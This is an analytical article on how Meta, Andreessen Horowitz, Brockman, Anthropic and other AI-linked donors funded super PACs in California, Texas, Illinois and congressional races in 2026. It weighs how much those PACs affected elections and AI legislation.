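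CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026) reports that outside money went both to districts where a Democrat faced a Republican and to safe Democratic districts where two kinds of Democrat competed. California Leads backed several Republicans who lost in a strong year for Democrats, including state senator Tony Strickland, Assemblymember Greg Wallis and Ed Musgrove, a Senate candidate in San Diego. Click would not discuss those defeats, but said the committee was proud of its winners and "we aren't taking our foot off the gas for 2028".

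The money seems to have had the most effect on which Democrat won a safe seat, and much less on which party won a competitive one. That can still be a good investment, because legislators in safe seats often stay for years and Democrats decide most AI bills in Sacramento. *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California's Legislature* (2026), a guest commentary published by CalMatters, charges that the donors are trying to "handpick the Legislature". That phrase overstates what they achieved, since the Legislature has 120 members and some of the nine winners would probably have won anyway.

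### Does unspent money intimidate lawmakers?

Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic assemblymember from Long Beach, and Catherine Bracy of TechEquity have both argued that a super PAC's money can intimidate lawmakers even if the committee never spends it. Legislators voting on an AI bill know that the committee has millions of dollars and that contribution limits make it very hard for candidates to match that, but they don't know whose races it will target. Asking for a weaker bill, or staying quiet about a strong one, can reduce the risk that it will target theirs. This influence costs the company almost nothing, since the same unspent money can worry all 120 legislators and still be available for the next election.

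The argument is plausible, and District 67 probably made it more so by showing legislators how quickly several million dollars could enter a race. However, Briceño, Kepner, Cohen and Elward were all candidates from outside the Legislature. Sitting members are better known and usually harder to beat, so attacks on newcomers are weak evidence that the committees would target an incumbent, or succeed if they did. Meta's refund also fits the argument poorly. If the company mainly wanted the committee's bank balance to frighten legislators, it had little reason to take out $3 million before the election, although the committee may still have kept a large reserve.

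The industry replies, with some justification, that technology companies are advocating for themselves like any other interest group. Unions support candidates who favor unions, the cardrooms spent half a million dollars on Briceño, and up to 80 percent of the contributions to outside groups in legislative races came from donors outside technology. If a large political fund intimidates legislators, then so do those of the unions, the real estate agents and the oil companies. Meta's conduct was therefore normal for Sacramento, but Lowenthal and Bracy could accept all of this and still think that legislators are afraid. A legislator also has more to fear from a donor who can put $20 million into a committee in one transfer than from one who has to raise it over several years.

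Legislators' votes are better evidence than either side's description of its motives, and they count against the strong version of the charge. The Legislature passed SB 53 and the strict chatbot bill AB 1064 within weeks of Meta announcing its super PAC in August 2025. After seeing the spending in the primaries, it also passed AB 1709, the social media law that Newsom signed in September 2026. Any legislators the money frightened were too few to stop that bill, probably the one that mattered most to Meta.

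Fear of the super PACs may still have had a smaller effect on legislation. Legislators narrowed AB 1064 before passing it, and in August 2026 they agreed to a data center compromise that included no construction moratorium. Fear might have contributed to either decision, but so might ordinary lobbying, the governor's objections or doubts about the bills themselves. Roll calls also don't show bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce. A fairer test would compare members facing difficult elections with members leaving because of term limits, on the same technology bills, before and after the committees appeared. If the money intimidates legislators, those facing difficult elections should have moved further toward the industry's positions.

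## How it compares with other AI super PACs

Meta California received less than a third of the $65 million that Meta put into state elections. The rest went to the American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP), which works in other states, partly through two smaller committees in Texas and Illinois. Two networks funded by other donors, Leading the Future and Public First, focused mainly on congressional races and took opposite sides on AI regulation.

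### Meta's committees in other states

Meta launched ATEP on September 23, 2025, four weeks after news of the California committee broke. According to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025), Brian Baker, a longtime Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, would run it and support state candidates from both parties. In California, by contrast, POLITICO had expected two of Meta's own policy executives to run the committee. Meta again promised only "tens of millions", but this time tax filings collected in ProPublica's *California*, a page on political groups based in the state, show that ATEP received $45 million the day after its launch.

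Axios described ATEP as a national committee, and the candidates it is known to have helped ran outside California, though its address is in Sausalito, California. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* instead describes both ATEP and Meta California as efforts to help candidates in California. Anastasakos reports that Meta's committees were most active in states considering AI bills or moratoriums on data centers.

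The two smaller committees, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, date from November 2025. Each received $2.75 million in the first three months of 2026. ATEP gave other political groups about $6 million, close to the $5.5 million the two received together. The $65 million also equals ATEP's $45 million plus Meta California's $20 million, so the money for Texas and Illinois almost certainly came out of ATEP's share and should not be added to it.

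Forge the Future supported Republicans. Waltens, an editor at the conservative news site Texas Scorecard, counted more than $1.2 million for 12 candidates before the March primary. About $495,000 went to Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Three candidates for the Texas Senate received between $152,000 and $194,000 each, and eight House members received less than $40,000 each. A comptroller doesn't vote on AI bills, but the office administers a sales-tax exemption for data centers, which may explain Meta's interest. The advertisement for Hancock praised his efforts to keep taxes low and didn't mention AI or data centers, according to a Houston Chronicle article reposted by the blog The Weaker Party (2026).

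Making Our Tomorrow spent about $750,000 supporting Democrats in four Illinois House primaries in March 2026, and one of them won, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. The winner, former Obama White House staffer Paul Kendrick, led his nearest rival in the 12th District by 48 percent to 23 in The Illinoize's *Legislative Primary Results*. Aja Kearney lost in the 34th District by 59 percent to 41. Adam Braun finished no better than third in the 13th, where the top two candidates had 42 and 28 percent. In the 40th, Jaime Andrade, a member of the House since 2013, lost to the progressive Miguel Alvelo-Rivera by 56 percent to 44, according to The Illinoize's *Hammond, Andrade Lose Primaries*.

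Andrade's defeat is the most surprising because he was the incumbent and House Democrats also spent heavily to support him. A committee funded by the sports-betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel also supported Andrade, Kearney and Braun, and lost only those three of its ten races that night. Meta's spending therefore can't fully explain the defeats. Both committees may have picked the same weak candidates or underestimated the same strong opponents.

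Texas and Illinois hold separate primaries for each party, which probably explains why Meta used separate committees there. A Republican voter in Texas might distrust a mailer from a group that also promoted Chicago Democrats. Separate committees can hire consultants who know each party's voters, and voters can't tell much about the donor from names like Making Our Tomorrow. Meta had less reason to divide its operation by party in California because of the state's top-two primary.

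### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Besides Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, its backers included Ron Conway, the investor Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Political consultants Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run it. They modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish hostile ones.

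The Leading the Future network wants light regulation under a single federal framework that would override state AI laws. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, began a $10 million advertising campaign for a national standard about a year before the midterms, according to Gizmodo. Only Congress can enact such a framework, so the network has good reason to concentrate on congressional races. Meta instead spent on state legislative races. If Congress enacts the framework, Meta will have less need for committees like Meta California, at least on AI.

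Two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, do most of the campaigning. A third, Building the Future, promotes data centers and began advertising only in mid-October 2026. Citation Needed's tracker lists $16.3 million in spending by American Mission, which had raised only $250,000 itself. American Mission presumably got the rest from the parent committee, so adding up what every affiliate received would count some donations twice.

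The $100 million was a total of pledges, and the money arrived more slowly. The network raised $50.8 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million that year and another $12.5 million by April 2026. Brockman and his wife Anna also gave $25 million. Brockman later canceled another planned gift of $25 million, Anastasakos reports. The known total is at least $75.8 million, and the canceled gift would have brought it to just over $100 million, almost exactly what the network had announced.

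Leading the Future named California, New York, Illinois and Ohio as its first four target states and previewed a California arm in February 2026. But California Leads and Grow California became the technology industry's main new committees in the state's legislative races, while Leading the Future focused on Congress.

### Public First

Public First began a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network, which supports stronger AI safeguards. It too has an arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. In July 2026, its nonprofit, Public First Action, announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

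Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an important funder, though accounts differ on what its money paid for. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) said in March that Anthropic funded Jobs and Democracy PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported in October that Anthropic had given millions of dollars to the associated nonprofit on condition that it not use the money on elections. Both can be right if the condition came with later gifts. Even with that condition, a large gift can help a network's election work by letting it save other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

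Public First is therefore not a grassroots alternative to industry money. Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big belong to networks that disagree about AI safeguards, but in the Illinois congressional primaries both opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy regulation of technology.

Their biggest fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District. One candidate, Assemblymember Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

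### The committees side by side

The amounts below are the best-documented figures and don't all cover the same period. Spending totals for the two congressional networks are incomplete.

| | Meta California | ATEP and its two affiliates | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Meta | Meta | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, through a nonprofit, and Dario Amodei |
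| Control | Meta's policy department | Brian Baker and Hilltop Public Solutions run ATEP | Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto | Founders Brad Carson and Chris Stewart |
| Level of government | California state offices and a ballot measure | State offices, including in Texas and Illinois | Mainly Congress | Mainly Congress |
| Party strategy | One committee for both parties | Republicans in Texas, Democrats in Illinois | Separate arms for each party | Separate arms for each party |
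| Money raised | $20 million | $45 million | At least $75.8 million | No reliable total |
| Known spending | About $1.8 million | About $2.1 million by the two affiliates through March 2026 | More than $8.1 million against Bores and about $10 million in the general election | About $15 million for Bores and $1.1 million for two Republicans |
| Refunded to Meta | $3 million | $22 million | None known | None known |
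| 2026 record | Becerra appears to have won the governorship | One win in four Illinois House primaries | Bores lost, as did its largest general-election bet | Bores lost; one of the two Republicans won |

The spending figures for the two affiliates come from ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow*, which show that each still had at least half of its money at the end of March. ATEP's $23 million after refunds is about $17.5 million more than it appears to have passed to them.

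### The national results

AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries and became much more cautious afterward. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

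The South Carolina candidate was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the US Senate. American Mission and Building the Future spent $4,801,981 to support her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent.

Other Republicans backed by the networks did little better. American Mission spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, who conceded in Montana's 1st District. In Florida's 25th District, the networks backed opposing candidates. Think Big spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Defending Our Values spent $857,426 on the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won by about five points. But Senator Pete Ricketts won in Nebraska, where Public First's network spent roughly $274,000 on him.

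Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates its side's success, because in the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for opposing AI regulation, Singer should have had an advantage over Moskowitz. Party probably mattered more, since many Republicans who had no help from AI companies also lost. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and were heading for at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*).

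Still, AI money had become a target in campaigns. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with Democratic advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. One advertisement attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican who lost in North Carolina, for having the support of an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so its count is better evidence of what campaigns said than of what moved voters. But voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, which suggests that the campaigns had found a real grievance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

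### Why California was different

California's technology donors did much better in legislative races, mostly because many of the candidates they backed were Democrats in safe seats, who could only benefit from the Democratic wave that defeated Graham and Flint.

The California money also mattered most in the June primaries, when voters were choosing between Democrats and the national mood against Republicans had less effect. Leading the Future and Public First spent heavily in primaries too, but in New York they were on opposite sides and their spending partly offset, while Grow California and California Leads were often on the same side.

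District size also made a difference. An Assembly district has about half a million residents, while South Carolina has more than five million. Interest groups spent $9.2 million in Assembly District 67, or nearly $19 per resident, while Leading the Future's affiliates spent less than $1 per resident on Graham. Voters also hear far less in the news about an Assembly candidate than about a US Senate candidate, so advertising can do more to shape their opinion. Still, Meta's candidates mostly lost in Illinois House races, where the districts are even smaller. Meta spent less than $200,000 per race there, and its candidates faced strong local opponents.

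### Are Meta and Leading the Future connected?

Ron Conway is the clearest connection between Meta's political spending and Leading the Future. He was one of Leading the Future's first backers, and his firm, SV Angel, helped Meta and Google fund California Leads. This overlap doesn't show that he passed plans between the two efforts, and he is not known to have funded Meta California or ATEP.

Published accounts of Leading the Future's filings do not list Meta among its major donors. Particle News treated Leading the Future and Meta's California committee as separate projects when both became public in August 2025. Meta and Leading the Future were active in Illinois at the same time, but in different contests. Leading the Future's Think Big spent $2.5 million on two congressional candidates, one of whom won, while Meta's Making Our Tomorrow was active only in state House races.

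Leading the Future focused on Congress because it wanted a federal law, while Meta focused on the states because it faced state bills that affected its products. Their different targets therefore don't prove that they agreed to divide the work. The law would generally allow such an agreement, since the ban on coordination concerns candidates and parties rather than other independent groups. Similar tactics don't prove a joint plan either. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs in Texas congressional primaries also used generic names and ads that didn't mention AI. Its examples of such names were the two arms of Public First, Leading the Future's main opponent.
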